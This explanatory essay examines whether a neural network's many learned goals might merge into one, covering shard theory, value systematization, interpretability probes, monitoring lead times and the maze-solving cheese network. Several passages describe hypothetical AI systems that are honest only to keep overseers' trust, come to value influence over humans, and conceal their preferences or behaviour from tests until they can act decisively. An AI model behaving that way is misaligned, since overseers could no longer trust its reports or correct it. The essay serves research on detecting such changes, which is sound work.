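# Internal signs that a neural network's goals are consolidating into one

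## Why a network's goals might consolidate, and how researchers look inside

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behavior from training, in which an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network's outputs score well on some measure. Nobody writes goals into the network directly, but training may leave it with several, each of which steers the network in some situations and has no effect in others. Some AI safety researchers expect that as systems grow more capable, these goals will consolidate into one objective that governs the network's choices in every context. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen. If it does, it is also unclear whether anyone could detect it in the numbers the network computes before its behavior changes.

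Two AI assistants with different goals can be indistinguishable in ordinary use. Both tell users the truth, finish their coding tasks and turn down requests for dangerous help. The first has a separate learned tendency behind each of these habits. The second has one objective, to keep the trust of the people who oversee it, and is honest, diligent and cautious because that serves the objective. If each made an error that no overseer could ever find, the first would still report it, because its tendency toward honesty is active whenever someone asks about the work, but the second would have no reason to. A developer would want to know beforehand which of the two it had built, and whether the first was turning into the second.

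### Shards

The idea that a network might have several goals comes largely from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022 as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward center activates. The brain then reinforces the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke, making them more likely in similar settings. The result is a shard, a learned influence on decisions that is active only in certain contexts.

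The entry on *shard theory* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, extends the claim to artificial networks. Reinforcement learning rewards some outcomes and strengthens whatever computations produced them, so when a shard's influence leads to reward, its circuits grow stronger and trigger more readily on similar inputs. On this account, an agent rewarded for collecting coins in caves and for avoiding fire in forests would acquire a coin shard and a fire shard, but not a general desire for reward or for anything else that covers both.

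A simplified formula helps to pin down what consolidation would change. Suppose a network with two shards scores an action *a* in a context *c* as

*w*₁(*c*) · *u*₁(*a*) + *w*₂(*c*) · *u*₂(*a*),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ rate the action by each goal and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ depend on the context. In the cave nearly all the weight falls on coins, in the forest on fire. The goals could consolidate in two ways. The weights could stop varying with context, so that one fixed sum decides everything, or a new goal *u*₃ could take over from both. Real shards may be cruder than this and rate nothing at all, but the people in this dispute often have one or the other of these changes in mind without saying which.

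### Does intelligence require a single goal?

Filan (2023), introducing a podcast interview with Pope, described the disagreement as a choice between "ruthless coherent utility optimization" and "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. An agent that maximizes expected utility picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers.

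The standard argument for expecting the optimizer is that incoherent preferences are wasteful. A traveler who prefers Berlin to Paris, Paris to Rome and Rome to Berlin will buy three tickets and end up back at the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, argues that strong and general optimization should remove any such waste that a human could spot in advance. Even an agent with a jumble of shifting drives may notice that it is losing money and change its behavior, or its programmers may notice and change it. Yudkowsky infers a path from simple, incoherent agents to advanced, coherent ones. Grace (2021) separates three routes by which this pressure could act: the agent reforms its own preferences, the process that makes the agent favors coherence, or coherent agents outcompete the rest. The second route can apply to a network in training without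 the network reflecting on itself.

The argument has two limits. First, it concerns how an agent appears from outside, so a set of shards that never work against each other would satisfy it as well as a single objective would. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* suggests that reformed agents would resemble their starting point, but with less conflict. A creature that was indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one would probably settle on twelve, and it would still want both colors. Second, the mathematics is weaker than people often assume. The argument usually relies on theorems supposed to prove that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are dominated by an available alternative. *There are no coherence theorems* contends that no theorem proves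 this. A commenter there found the complaint unfair, because one could dismiss the impossibility theorems about voting in the same way, by pointing out that their assumptions don't always hold. Even if the commenter is right, whether the assumptions fit trained networks is an empirical question.

Humans, on the other hand, show that general intelligence does not require a single objective. People have many goals, which come and go with the situation and which hardly anyone reduces to one. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) defends the broader principle that expectations about artificial general intelligence (AGI) should rest on the only general intelligence anyone has observed, that of animals and especially humans. In *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, applies the point to this dispute and asks advocates of the single objective to explain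 why neither people nor large trained models have one. The human example does not settle whether a much more capable mind, or one that developed differently, would also keep many goals.

The usual reply is that people fall short of some threshold past which goals unify. One commenter under DragonGod's post imagines a shard-based agent trained to the lowest sufficient level of superintelligence. It would examine itself, notice that a mess of context-dependent influences drives its decisions, and refine them into something like a utility function to get more of what it wants. The commenter adds that humans are not a counterexample because they cannot modify themselves. DragonGod credits Rob Bensinger with a similar suggestion, that agents may modify themselves to become more coherent over time. Another commenter instead puts humans just above a "civilization-building criticality threshold".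 In this commenter's account, the quickest way to get from evolved life to a coherent agent is to build one, so people remain muddled even though their successors are coherent.

Thane Ruthenis gives the most developed version of the argument in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). Ruthenis holds that general intelligence is a binary property, like a computer's ability to run any program, and that a distinct component implements it. Once that component matures, "shards would lose direct control over the AGI's decisions". In this account, a shard that opposes plans harmful to people recognizes such plans only in the mental contexts where training formed it. A system that devises new ways of thinking about the world can frame a harmful plan so that the shard never activates, and can later remove the shard without resistance, much as a person uses exposure therapy to get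 rid of a phobia.

Ruthenis, however, does not place people below the threshold, and says they have the full algorithm for general intelligence but "it just doesn't have write-access to certain regions of our minds". The threshold reply could therefore mean either that people are not intelligent enough or that they lack only the power to edit themselves. In the first case, more capable networks should consolidate as a matter of course. In the second, capability alone may change little, and consolidation would depend on whether a system can influence its own weights.

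Both claims are hard to test because each sets aside the only well-studied general intelligence. DragonGod accused the first commenter of assuming the conclusion. In 2023, Ruthenis did offer something to check, counting the lack of scientific breakthroughs from language models as some evidence that they were still below the threshold. Models have since produced major new results in mathematics, so by that measure, either models have passed the threshold or Ruthenis put it in the wrong place.

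### Value systematization

*Value systematization* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, contains the most explicit proposal for how several goals would become one. Ngo defines value systematization as a process in which an agent learns to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. He models it on scientific progress, in which Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity. Utilitarianism is the clearest example among human values. A person starts with ordinary moral intuitions about honesty, loyalty and harm, and comes to see all of them as matters of welfare.

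Two pressures govern the process. One is simplicity, which favors a few general values, and the other is conservatism, which favors keeping existing values. Ngo looks for both in how networks learn. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, changes weights in small steps, so it tends to preserve what is already there. It also has a known bias toward simple solutions, which may explain grokking, where a network suddenly generalizes better long after its training scores have leveled off. In short, Ngo describes value systematization as "grokking values".

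An AI system's goals might consolidate as follows. Early training rewards a mixture of values, some welcome (obedience, honesty) and some not (appearing trustworthy whether or not it is deserved). At first the welcome values keep the others in check. Then the system comes to represent several of its values as cases of something broader. For example, it might come to treat both emotional connection with humans and the appearance of trustworthiness as ways of gaining influence over humans. If honesty survives, it does so as a means to that influence. Ngo also gives benign examples, such as human morality and cooperation with other AIs merging into benevolence toward other agents.

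Ngo thinks shard theorists tend to miss how much can be lost in this process, because a negotiation among shards can end in a coalition that leaves some of them almost no power. Ngo calls the opposite process value concretization. For example, a system that values acquiring resources may end up valuing only money if it then trains only where money is the available resource. Ngo also expects early general AI to be more conservative than people, because networks have more capacity and more data than brains and so less need to simplify. He acknowledges that the whole proposal is speculative.

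One commenter asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W instead. W might be a useful summary for quick planning, the commenter argued, but the agent would keep checking its plans against X, Y and Z. The same commenter doubted that the human cases carry over to gradient descent, since people systematize their values mostly when they do moral philosophy. Another asked why conflicts between values need resolving, since people commonly go with whichever value feels stronger at the moment.

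Ngo answers that unsystematized values are often undefined in the cases that matter. For example, someone might believe that it is permissible to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, that it is wrong to push a man in front of it, and that using a lever is morally no different from using one's hands. This person has no procedure for deciding what to do. A capable mind will probably be able to notice and repair parts of its thinking that do not make sense. The critic was not persuaded, because people with conflicting rules still act in the end, which suggests that they already weigh those rules implicitly.

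The critic's own explanation is that minds model the world at several levels of abstraction and, for convenience, translate their values into the more abstract levels. Someone who likes Bob and Alice finds it useful to like people in general when they start reasoning about whole societies. An ideal agent would value people in general only as a means of serving Bob and Alice. Humans gradually come to value people in general for their own sake, because human values drift. Ngo agrees that drift plays a part, but thinks the new abstraction usually changes the old value too. After Darwin, for example, biologists concluded that their old notion of an organism's fitness had never been well defined.

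The exchange matters for detecting consolidation from a network's internals. If the critic is right, a network could contain a broad, simple value that is active in many contexts and still pursue its old goals. Researchers who found such a value would also have to learn whether the older goals still change the network's decisions when they conflict with it.

### The view that strong coherence is unnatural

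Besides doubting the mechanism, DragonGod suspects that strong coherence is unnatural for any mind produced by a search process such as evolution or gradient descent. He calls a system strongly coherent if its decisions closely approximate maximizing the expected value of a single fixed utility function. Evolution selected mammals only for spreading their genes, yet they came to value play, friendship and safety for their own sake, although these began as means to reproduction. Training on a single reward signal may well produce many values too. The analogy is suggestive, but evolution and gradient descent differ in many ways, and DragonGod labels the whole post "low confidence speculation".

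He also answers the threshold reply by asking his critics whether they would take a pill that made them expected utility maximizers. He would refuse because the change would destroy most of what he currently cares about, and he expects a shard-based agent to refuse for the same reason. A commenter objected that an agent that declines to change itself can still build a separate system with a fixed goal. Consolidation would then happen in the successor, and researchers watching only the first network would miss it.

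A commenter with the username cfoster0 takes a position in between, expecting learned agents to be goal-directed through shards that interfere with each other less and less. These agents would resolve the conflicts they notice among things they care about a great deal. But they would not become utility maximizers in general, because that would require changes their existing preferences oppose. Turner has similarly described utility as "a measuring stick which is pragmatically useful in certain situations", which keeps shards from wasting resources but doesn't replace them. This seems the most plausible forecast for the near term, but it would make measurement difficult, because several goals becoming better coordinated could look much like a single goal emerging.

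DragonGod asked for a demonstration that systems become more coherent with longer training or greater scale. DragonGod also asked for an analysis of the internal workings of sophisticated game-playing agents, such as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, to find out how coherent they are.

### Why behavior may be a late sign

Behavior can show whether a network has one goal or several only in situations where those goals would lead to different actions. Training tends to remove these situations, or at least make them rare, because it rewards the same behavior whichever goal produced it. The second of the two assistants described at the start passes every test that the first passes. More tests help only if someone thinks of a situation where trust and honesty require different actions, and the assistant does not recognize it as a test.

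Ngo describes how the delay could arise. A system may behave well because it values behaving well, then systematize its values, and then keep its conduct unchanged until it can act more decisively. Its internal representation of good conduct need not change much either, even though the role of that representation shifts from an end to a means. Ngo adds that unfamiliar inputs might trigger the whole process, just as a politician might think hard about what to do with power only after winning the election. In that case there would be no consolidation to find during training, so no instrument could give early warning of it.

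Ruthenis also expects the internal change to come slightly before the behavioral one. A new general-intelligence component might start out weak, with old heuristics overriding it most of the time, but he thinks it is more likely to be fairly powerful from the start. He considers running detection tools throughout training and stopping at the first sign, but he thinks the behavioral change could follow that sign by as little as a few training steps. He warns that if the component does start out weak, tools developed on the old heuristics could miss it because it would contribute so little to what the system does.

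### Reading and editing activations

Researchers look inside a network by studying its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. When a language model reads the word "bank", for instance, each layer produces thousands of activations, which differ depending on whether the sentence is about rivers or money. Because activations change with every input while weights stay fixed after training, activations are the natural place to look for goals that depend on context.

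A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict some quantity. To probe for preference, a researcher could record a model's activations on a thousand task descriptions, fit the weights so that the sum predicts how often the model picks each task, and test the probe on tasks not used in the fitting. Neuroscientists look for a value signal in human brain scans in a broadly similar way. Probes can detect information that the network doesn't use. For example, a model may represent which tasks people enjoy because it was trained on text about people, but choose its own tasks on other grounds. Researchers must also decide beforehand what to probe for. Sparse autoencoders partly relax this requirement by breaking activations into many candidate features.

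To find out whether an internal pattern has any effect, researchers have to intervene. In steering, they add a vector to the network's activations, or edit the activations directly, and watch what the network does. For example, while a model reads about a task it normally avoids, researchers could add the direction that a preference probe found and see whether the model now chooses that task. In one maze-solving network, researchers redirected the agent by editing a handful of activations that track a piece of cheese. If behavior shifts as predicted, and random vectors of the same size have no such effect, the direction probably plays some part in choice. But a large enough change can put a network in states it would never reach on its own, and its behavior there may reveal little about how it normally works.

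Activation swapping, also called activation patching, reduces that problem by using activations the network produced itself. A researcher might run a model on a prompt that it answers honestly and on a nearly identical prompt that it answers with flattery. The researcher then copies one layer's activations from the first run into the second and checks whether the model now answers honestly. If it does, something at that layer causes the difference. But the copy also includes everything else the layer encodes, so narrowing the cause down to a goal takes many smaller swaps, repeated in contexts where the suspected goals would lead to different choices.

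## What would count as an internal sign of consolidation

Consolidation happens during training, so detecting it requires repeating a measurement on checkpoints, the copies of a network that researchers save partway through. At least four measurements could work, but they track different things, and a network could show most of the signs of consolidation while its goals were still directly opposed.

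### Four candidate signs

The most direct sign would be a fall in the number of goal circuits that researchers can edit separately. In an agent with separate coin and fire shards, suppressing the activations that represent coins should stop the agent from collecting coins but leave it just as wary of fire. Researchers could repeat such edits at every checkpoint and record which pursuits each edit disrupts. If the goals consolidated, edits that used to disrupt one pursuit would start to disrupt them all. An edit can also disrupt every pursuit by damaging the network in general, so researchers would have to check that the agent's other abilities survived. The count would also leave out any circuits that researchers had not found.

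Goal directions from different contexts might also line up. To check this, researchers fit a linear probe for preference in each context and compare the probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Low values are hard to interpret, because perpendicular probes can give identical readings. This could happen if two activations always rise and fall together and each probe relies on a different one. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, warn against reading too much into low similarity for this kind of reason. They fitted probes to seven personas, the characters a language model can adopt, and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.09, although each probe partly predicted the other personas' preferences.

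Probe transfer avoids the problem because it uses a probe's predictions instead of comparing weights. Researchers fit a probe to the network's preferences in one context, apply it unchanged in another, and correlate its predictions with the preferences the network shows there. A correlation of 1 means the probe transfers perfectly, and 0 means its predictions don't track the network's preferences in the new context.

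Finally, the network might come to rank its options the same way in every context. Researchers can fit utility scores to the network's choices in each of two contexts and correlate the two sets of scores. The size of any single score has no meaning because, as Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, doubling every score or adding ten to each leaves the preferences the same. Agreement between rankings comes closest to what consolidation means, but scores fitted to choices only describe behavior. Researchers would have to read the scores from the activations to get an internal sign, and those scores would have to converge before the choices did to provide an early one.

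### One scale, two goals

Suppose a language model chooses among four tasks: tutoring a student, planning a party, spreading a rumor and writing a threat. In context 1 it acts as a helpful assistant, and in context 2 it plays the villain of a story. Its activations along one internal direction are 2, 1, −1 and −2 for these tasks in context 1, and −2, −1, 1 and 2 in context 2. In both contexts, the model picks the available task with the higher value.

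A probe fitted to the assistant's preferences would find this direction. On the villain's activations it would give −2, −1, 1 and 2, which are exactly the villain's preferences, so it transfers perfectly (r = 1). Yet the goals are opposed, with a correlation of −1 between the two sets of ratings. Each set averages zero, so this correlation is the sum of the products, −4 − 1 − 1 − 4 = −10, divided by the sum of squares in either context, 10.

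The table compares this case with three others.

| Internal directions | Ratings in context 1 | Ratings in context 2 | Probe transfer | Utility correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 2, 1, −1, −2 | −2, −1, 1, 2 | 1 | −1 | One scale, opposed goals |
| Same | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 1 | 1 | One scale, goals agree |
| Unrelated | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 2, 1, −1, −2 | near 0 | 1 | Two scales, goals agree |
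| Unrelated | 2, 1, −1, −2 | −2, −1, 1, 2 | near 0 | −1 | Two scales, opposed goals |

(With only four tasks, an unrelated direction could correlate with the ratings by chance. The values near 0 assume a much larger set.)

A network can therefore have a shared value scale without having a single goal. In the top row, the probe transfers, the directions have a cosine similarity of 1, and editing the shared direction would change choices in both contexts. Only the rankings show the conflict. Similarly, two people who bid against each other at an auction both express what they want in dollars, but this doesn't imply that they want the same thing.

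Training might well produce a shared scale in a network with many goals, because the part of the network that turns ratings into actions would then need only one rule, to take the option with the higher rating. A shared scale could also help the goals consolidate later, since a network can trade coins against safety from fire only if it rates both in comparable units. But this is speculation, and the goals could just as well keep taking turns throughout training, even with a shared scale.

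A probe that merely repeated the assistant's preferences would transfer perfectly in the second row of the table but score −1 in the top row, so perfect transfer is less informative in the second row. Researchers should therefore compare a probe's transfer with the utility correlation. Transfer well above that baseline suggests that the probe's direction tracks what the network prefers in its current context, but it is not evidence that the preferences are converging.

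The third row is harder to classify. Abel and Ho distinguish the form of a goal from its meaning, and say two representations have the same meaning if they rank behaviors in the same order of preference. Their example is a person who could aim either to eat out less or to cook at home more. By that standard, the network in the third row has one goal in two forms. But researchers have seen the two forms agree only on the options they tested. Accepting an invitation to dinner at a friend's house, for example, helps someone eat out less but not cook at home more. Two separate mechanisms in a network could likewise rank options differently on a new kind of task, so agreement between rankings is stronger evidence of consolidation when the options are varied and the ratings lie on one scale.

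### Coherent choices can come from many goals

Checking whether a network's choices are coherent can't replace examining its internals, because a network with many goals can also choose coherently. If its preferences are transitive, meaning that they never run in a circle, a single utility function can describe them. But a fixed weighted sum of many goals also gives each option one number, and ranking options by that number is always transitive. Decision analysts build such sums deliberately. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) surveys the use of utility functions with many attributes for problems such as where to put an airport, where planners might weigh cost against noise and safety. The resulting choices are coherent, but the planners still have all their original concerns.

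Other ways of combining goals do produce incoherent choices. Suppose an agent has three goals that rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and it chooses whichever of two options ranks higher under more of the goals. It will then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people's actual preferences are often not transitive, so utility theory fails to describe them even approximately in many economic situations. A cycle like this is some evidence that an agent has several goals, but finding no cycles is little evidence that it has only one.

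Economists have also tried to count the goals behind a set of choices. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) looks for the smallest number of rankings such that every choice is the best available option under at least one of them. In one example, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking of the dishes explains both orders, but two rankings do. When the number of options N is large, almost every possible pattern of choices needs N − 1 rankings, so finding that two are enough would show a lot of structure.

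The count of goals can be too high or too low. It is too high if the diner has only one goal, a good dinner, and takes frog's legs on the menu as a sign that the kitchen can be trusted with a steak, as may be the case. Kalai and colleagues also describe a decision procedure for which the count would be too low, because it has two goals but its choices fit a single ranking. For example, an assistant might pick the most useful task if at least one clears some bar for usefulness, and otherwise pick the easiest. Which goal the assistant follows depends on the tasks available, but its choices fit one list that ranks the tasks above the bar by usefulness, then the rest by ease.

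Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, prove more generally that even a researcher who knows exactly how several selves combine their preferences into a decision typically can't rule out any pattern of choices unless the number of selves is limited. They conclude that researchers need reliable information about that number from another source. Such information is hard to get for people, but a neural network's activations might provide it, which is perhaps the best reason to look inside the network.

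An agent that never wastes resources may still not have a single utility function. *Why Not Subagents?*, a forum post, repeats an argument from finance that a market of traders who each maximize their own utility can't be exploited, yet the market as a whole maximizes no utility function, because its preferences depend on its history. A network with several goals could behave the same way, swapping one outcome for another only when the new one was no worse by any of its goals, and otherwise keeping what it had.

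### Should a fixed sum count as one objective?

If a network maximizes a fixed weighted sum of its goals, they have consolidated in the sense that anyone who knows the formula can predict every choice the network makes. *Value systematization* describes a stronger change, in which an old value survives only as a means to a broader one and loses its force whenever it stops serving that purpose. A network that maximizes 0.6 times honesty plus 0.4 times influence still has a reason to report an error that nobody would find, unlike an assistant that is honest only to keep its overseers' trust.

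It seems best to call a fixed sum of goals a weak form of consolidation and the replacement of old goals a strong form, and to say which one the evidence supports. Transitive choices, a shared scale and matching rankings are compatible with both, but editing the representation of each goal separately could distinguish them. If researchers suppressed the representation of influence, honesty should survive in a network that used the sum but weaken in one that was honest only for the sake of influence.

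Combining goals is also different from combining the behaviors each goal would produce. Abel and Ho illustrate this with a rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue cheese in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink cheese in another. Averaging the two routes could send the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. Combining the goals before planning would give a route that collects all three. Shards that each influence the next action would produce something like the averaged route, so finding the planned route in a new situation would be evidence that the goals are combined before planning, though they might still not have merged into one.

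### Representing, believing and pursuing

A network can represent a goal without pursuing it, as a language model does with the murderer's aims when it writes a crime novel, so all four signs are informative only if the activations help cause the network's own choices. Gilg and colleagues make a related distinction between evaluative and descriptive representations. A model can represent an ice cream as good or as cold, but only the first rates how favorable the ice cream is to the model in its current context. They set three conditions for calling a direction evaluative: it predicts what the model prefers, its response to a task changes when the model's preference for that task changes, and steering along it changes what the model chooses.

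A probe can find a goal in a network's activations even when editing those activations doesn't change the network's behavior. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, navigated grids toward a goal square. A nonlinear probe recovered the goal's location in 83 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the size of the grid, although it often marked neighboring squares too. The researchers then swapped in activations from grids where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Swapping a single layer at the kind of position where the probe had worked didn't change the model's actions. The swap had an effect only when it covered all layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the action. The model probably used the goal's location even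 though the single-layer edits failed, so a failed edit is weak evidence that a network lacks a goal.

An agent's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its goals, which complicates matters further. Arghal and colleagues decoded the model's map of each grid and compared its moves with the best moves on that map. On average, about 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal but using an inaccurate map. The figure probably overstates how often this happened, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid, so some wrong moves would match the map by chance.

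In a further test, the grid contained a key but no door to unlock. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it toward the key. Training may have left it with an attraction to keys, which would be a small shard, or it may have expected to need the key, as video game players usually do. Arghal and colleagues suspect that associations from training were competing with the goal in the prompt, but the moves alone do not show which kind of association it was.

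A network's conduct can become uniform without any change in its goals. An assistant might learn that honesty earns approval from customers, then from programmers, then from everyone, and end up honest everywhere because its beliefs have changed. Psychologists study a similar problem in animals by changing an outcome and watching whether behavior changes too. If experimenters move the water in a maze and a rat soon stops going to the old spot, the rat was probably after the water rather than repeating a habit. Researchers could test a network the same way, for example by credibly telling it that honesty will no longer earn approval in one context, then checking both its choices and its internal ratings there.

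### Lead time and false alarms

An internal sign is a warning only if it comes before the change in behavior. Its lead time is the amount of training between the two:

lead time = *t*(behavior changes) − *t*(internal alarm).

Lead time is easy to inflate, because a researcher who already knows when behavior changed can nearly always find some activation that moved earlier. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) sets stricter rules. The behavioral event must be the crossing of a fixed threshold. The alarm may go off only once, and it gets no credit if it goes off after the event. Researchers choose the alarm's threshold on one set of training runs, freeze it, and score it on new ones. They also need runs in which the event never happens, because the false-alarm rate is the share of those runs in which the alarm goes off.

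Howe applied these rules to induction, a simple ability in which a language model continues a repeated sequence by copying what came next last time. The ability depends on a component that looks back at the previous word or symbol. Across 30 small networks, an alarm on that component went off a median of 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15 percent of training. The best threshold on the training loss, the error that training minimizes, was equally good at predicting the order in which the networks would acquire the ability, but its median lead was only 50 steps.

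Howe then tried to make the alarm fail by using an artificial language in which looking back one symbol is useful for other reasons. The alarm went off in all ten runs where the networks could not acquire induction. A combined alarm, which also required a partial improvement in behavior, produced no false alarms in those runs and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe's results concern one ability in very small networks, with a precursor that researchers already understood. Nobody has a precursor for consolidation that is understood as well.

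A shared value scale could produce the same kind of false alarm. To test this, researchers could train a network that is rewarded for opposite choices in two contexts until the end of training, so that consolidating its goals would reduce its reward. If the network developed a shared scale anyway, the scale by itself would be useless as a sign of consolidation.

A monitor can detect dangerous checkpoints accurately without giving early warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked models whose training on narrow material, such as risky financial advice, made them misbehave much more widely. The monitor used seven directions in the activations, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. It missed 1.8 percent of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0 percent of safe ones. But in the 24 runs that became dangerous,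 it raised the alarm before the behavioral threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterward in four. The median lead was zero. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so counting by checkpoint treated some possible early warnings as errors. Howe's rule of counting whole runs avoids this.

An internal sign of consolidation should be compared with a well-designed behavioral test. Ordinary behavior is too weak a comparison because old and new goals often lead to the same actions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested each trained agent in mazes containing two objects. It ran 100 episodes for every pair and recorded how often the agent reached each object first or reached neither within 200 steps. Running the same test on every checkpoint could show a change in preference long before it mattered in the original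 task. With 100 episodes, an increase from 50 to 60 percent in how often the agent chose an object would be just about detectable.

To be useful as an early warning, an internal sign should appear before that behavioral shift at the same false-alarm rate. A sign that appears at the same time as the shift may still save money, which is how Nghiem and colleagues justify their monitor. There is more reason to look for internal signs if a network can recognize the forced choice as a test and hide its preference, but then researchers also lose the behavioral event they need to measure the lead time.

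## The maze-solving network and its cheese channels

Researchers first reported finding an internal goal representation in a network that controls a cartoon mouse looking for cheese in mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on context, and that simple edits to its activations can redirect it. Alex Turner, who proposed and supervised the project, wanted to know whether shards exist in a real network. The team studied a single finished network, so the results show what several goals might look like inside a network but not whether they would have merged with more training.

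### One network out of fifteen

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the task to a 2019 proposal by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. If the reward is always in the same place during training, an agent may learn to go to that place instead of to the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested this by training an agent with cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went competently to the corner.

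They trained 15 such networks. For network *n*, the cheese appeared at random in the *n* × *n* squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with *n* = 5. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and assigns a probability to each of the four moves and to staying put. It has no memory. The mouse starts at the bottom left and earns 10 points for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. Training covered 100,000 mazes and 200 million steps.

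In the comments on the forum post that first described the work, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), Turner argued that the 5 × 5 network is more revealing than the 1 × 1 network. When the cheese is always in the corner square, going to the corner earns the full reward, so a network could easily learn that goal. When the cheese can be anywhere in a 5 × 5 region, the mouse still has to find it after reaching the corner. Yet the trained mouse often heads for the corner when the cheese is somewhere else. Turner concluded that it had learned several goals, not all of which would maximize reward on their own, and that this refutes very confident claims that reinforcement learning selects for reward-maximizing goals. Another commenter doubted that anyone holds such an extreme view, since it would predict that networks simply memorize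 their training data.

Put more plainly, the network learned to "go up and to the right, then go to any cheese nearby". In training these are two stages of one procedure, and they conflict only when the cheese is outside its usual region. This behavior still fits the definition of shards, but it suggests that a network can acquire rival goals that never conflicted during training.

### What decides between cheese and corner

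Mini and colleagues examined mazes with a decision square, a fork where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. They began with 10,000 random mazes and discarded those that had no fork or had cheese in the training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. The team then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum, using three distances:

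- from the cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line
- from the fork to the cheese, in steps
- from the fork to the cheese, in a straight line

The regression was right 82.4 percent of the time on mazes not used to fit it. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The distance to the corner mattered most, since accuracy fell to 75.9 percent without it but stayed close to 82 percent when the team dropped either of the others. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues describe one maze in which the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese on its way to the top right, and another in which it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese near the start.

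Predictable choices do not prove that the mouse has several goals, because a single objective would also make it predictable. Suppose the mouse valued cheese at *V*₁ and the corner at *V*₂, and discounted both by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step it had to take. At a fork *a* steps from the cheese and *b* steps from the corner, it would choose the cheese if *V*₁γᵃ > *V*₂γᵇ, which is the same as

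*a* − *b* < ln(*V*₁/*V*₂) / ln(1/γ).

The right-hand side is a constant, so only the number of extra steps to the cheese would matter. The mazes have no loops, so the path from the cheese to the corner runs through the fork and is *a* + *b* steps long. For a given *a*, cheese farther from the corner tends to mean a longer walk from the fork to the corner, which should make the mouse more likely to choose the cheese, but it was less likely to. A utility function that made cheese worth more near the corner could still fit the data, but it would mostly restate the context-dependence it was supposed to explain.

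Turner had used shard theory to predict that the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese would matter. The mouse sees the whole maze at once, so a good planner would ignore how close the cheese is through a wall, but a tendency triggered by the sight of nearby cheese would respond to it. However, the evidence for this effect is weak. In a second batch of 10,000 mazes, the distance had no predictive value in some regressions. When Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 of the 15 networks, its coefficient was zero for three of them and had the wrong sign for a fourth.

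Two goals may also be too few to explain the mouse's behavior. In some mazes it goes to neither the cheese nor the corner, and in one it settles well below the top-right region. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues at first treated such cases as exceptions, but later decided that the mouse's goals were richer than getting cheese and going to the top right.

### Channels that follow the cheese

To find the cheese goal inside the network, the team looked at a layer about halfway through. Its 32,768 activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that works roughly like a map of the maze. Peli Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the cheese moved to the left, so did the positive values. Looking through the rest by eye, the team found 11 channels that tracked the cheese. Setting channel 55 to zero slightly weakened the mouse's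 attraction to cheese and had no other visible effect.

Mini and colleagues then tested whether these channels carry the cheese's position and little else by swapping activations between mazes. They ran the network on a second maze with different walls, copied the activations of the 11 channels into the network's run on the first maze, and let the remaining layers finish. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, a swap from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, swaps changed the most likely move at the fork 40 percent of the time when the cheese was in a different place, and 11 percent of the time when it was in the same place.

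The 11 percent suggests that the channels also carry some other information. The 40 percent is harder to judge, because even a perfect set of cheese channels would not score 100 percent. Both cheese positions may lie in the same direction from the fork, or the mouse may be heading for the corner anyway.

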